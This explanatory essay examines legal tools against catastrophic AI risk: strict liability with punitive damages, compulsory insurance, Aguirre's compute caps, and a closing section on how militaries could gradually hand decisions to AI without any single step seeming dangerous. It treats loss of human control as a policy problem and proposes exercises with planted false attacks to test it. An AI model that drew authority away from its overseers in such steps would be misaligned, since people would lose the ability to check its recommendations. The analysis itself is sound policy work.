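Most catastrophic risks from AI would come through companies, which courts can hold liable while the harm is still small. Law professor Gabriel Weil's 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes strict liability for developers of dangerous AI. If a smaller accident shows that a developer also risked harm too large to compensate or insure, the developer would pay punitive damages reflecting that larger risk.

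In the microbe example, suppose that skipping a review also adds one chance in 1,000 of a minor escape that does $2 million of harm. The firm's expected liability is then $2,000 for the minor escape and $5,000 for the disaster, still far below the $20,000 it saves. To make up the missing $95,000, a court would have to add $95 million to the damages for each minor escape. The firm would then be paying for the disaster in advance, starting with the first minor escape. It can pay that amount, so it would keep the review.

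American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would have to change the law. The Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. An award of nine times the compensation would be $18 million here, bringing the firm's total expected liability to $25,000, just enough to preserve the review. At three times, the limit Florida's attorney general wants the court to apply to Tesla, the total would be $13,000 and the firm would skip the review.

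The award also depends on a probability that nobody can observe. If one expert tells the jury that the risk of disaster is one in a million and another says one in a billion, the required award could be $95 million or $95,000. A disaster may also come without warning. If minor escapes were a hundred times rarer, the court would need to award $9.5 billion in each case, more than the firm is worth. The prospect of such damages also gives firms a reason to hide small accidents, which the scheme relies on as evidence.

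Weil would add compulsory insurance, so that a firm has more at stake than its own assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring insurance tends to increase care only if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. If the insurer can see whether the firm reviews its designs, coverage of more than $15 billion would make skipping the review in the original example cost more than it saves. If the insurer can't see this, the firm's incentive to do the review stays at about $5,000 at most, and coverage for the full harm would remove that incentive.

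Today's special insurance policies for AI have limits in the tens of millions of dollars, hundreds of times too small to provide $15 billion of cover. If the law required that much and no insurer sold it, the requirement would act as a ban. This may be the right outcome, since an activity nobody will insure could be one that should wait. But Shavell finds that requiring firms to hold insurance or assets equal to the full harm can be too strict, because it excludes some firms whose work is worth its risks.

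Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, would combine liability with outright limits. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes strict, joint and several liability for systems that are all three of highly autonomous, general and capable. "Joint and several" means a victim can collect the full damages from any of the responsible companies. If the microbe firm had bought its AI from a supplier worth $45 billion, the two together could lose up to $50 billion. The supplier alone would face $45,000 in expected damages from each skipped review, so it would have good reason to make the $20,000 review a condition of sale. Aguirre would also make executives personally liable for gross negligence and ease the rules for weaker or narrower systems.

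He does not trust liability to control the most powerful systems, so for those he proposes a hard cap on computing power of 10²⁷ calculations to train a model and 10²⁰ a second to run it. Governments could check compliance with this cap more easily than they could check that humans control a launch, because few manufacturers make advanced chips and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But computing power is a crude measure of danger. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so the cap would have to fall over time, and some companies would have to give up useful, harmless products.

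### When no single decision is the dangerous one

A ban on delegating a decision requires someone to identify that decision in advance. A launch order is easy to identify, but authority can also pass to machines in steps that each seem harmless. A military command might first let AI filter out faulty sensor readings. Later it might let the AI rank the remaining threats, then draft the president's options, then recommend one. After ten years, officers may rarely look at the raw data, even though nobody proposed that AI should decide whether to go to war.

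Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control in this way to AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and without the AI gaining control of anything. They cite work by Kulveit and colleagues on how economies, cultures and states could drift away from what people want through incremental changes. Aguirre's cap would not prevent this, because every system involved could be well below it. Liability has an advantage here, because a court can examine the whole chain of events after an accident even if legislators did not foresee each step, but that is no help after a nuclear war.

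The objection is weaker than it may seem, because losing control of small matters doesn't always mean losing control of large ones, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. A general who no longer checks the sensor filter can still refuse to recommend a launch. It matters whether she would refuse when the filter is wrong, and a command could test this by planting false attacks in its exercises. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar test for office software. If officers recommended a launch in most of the exercises, too much authority would already have passed to the machine, even if no one could identify the step where this happened.
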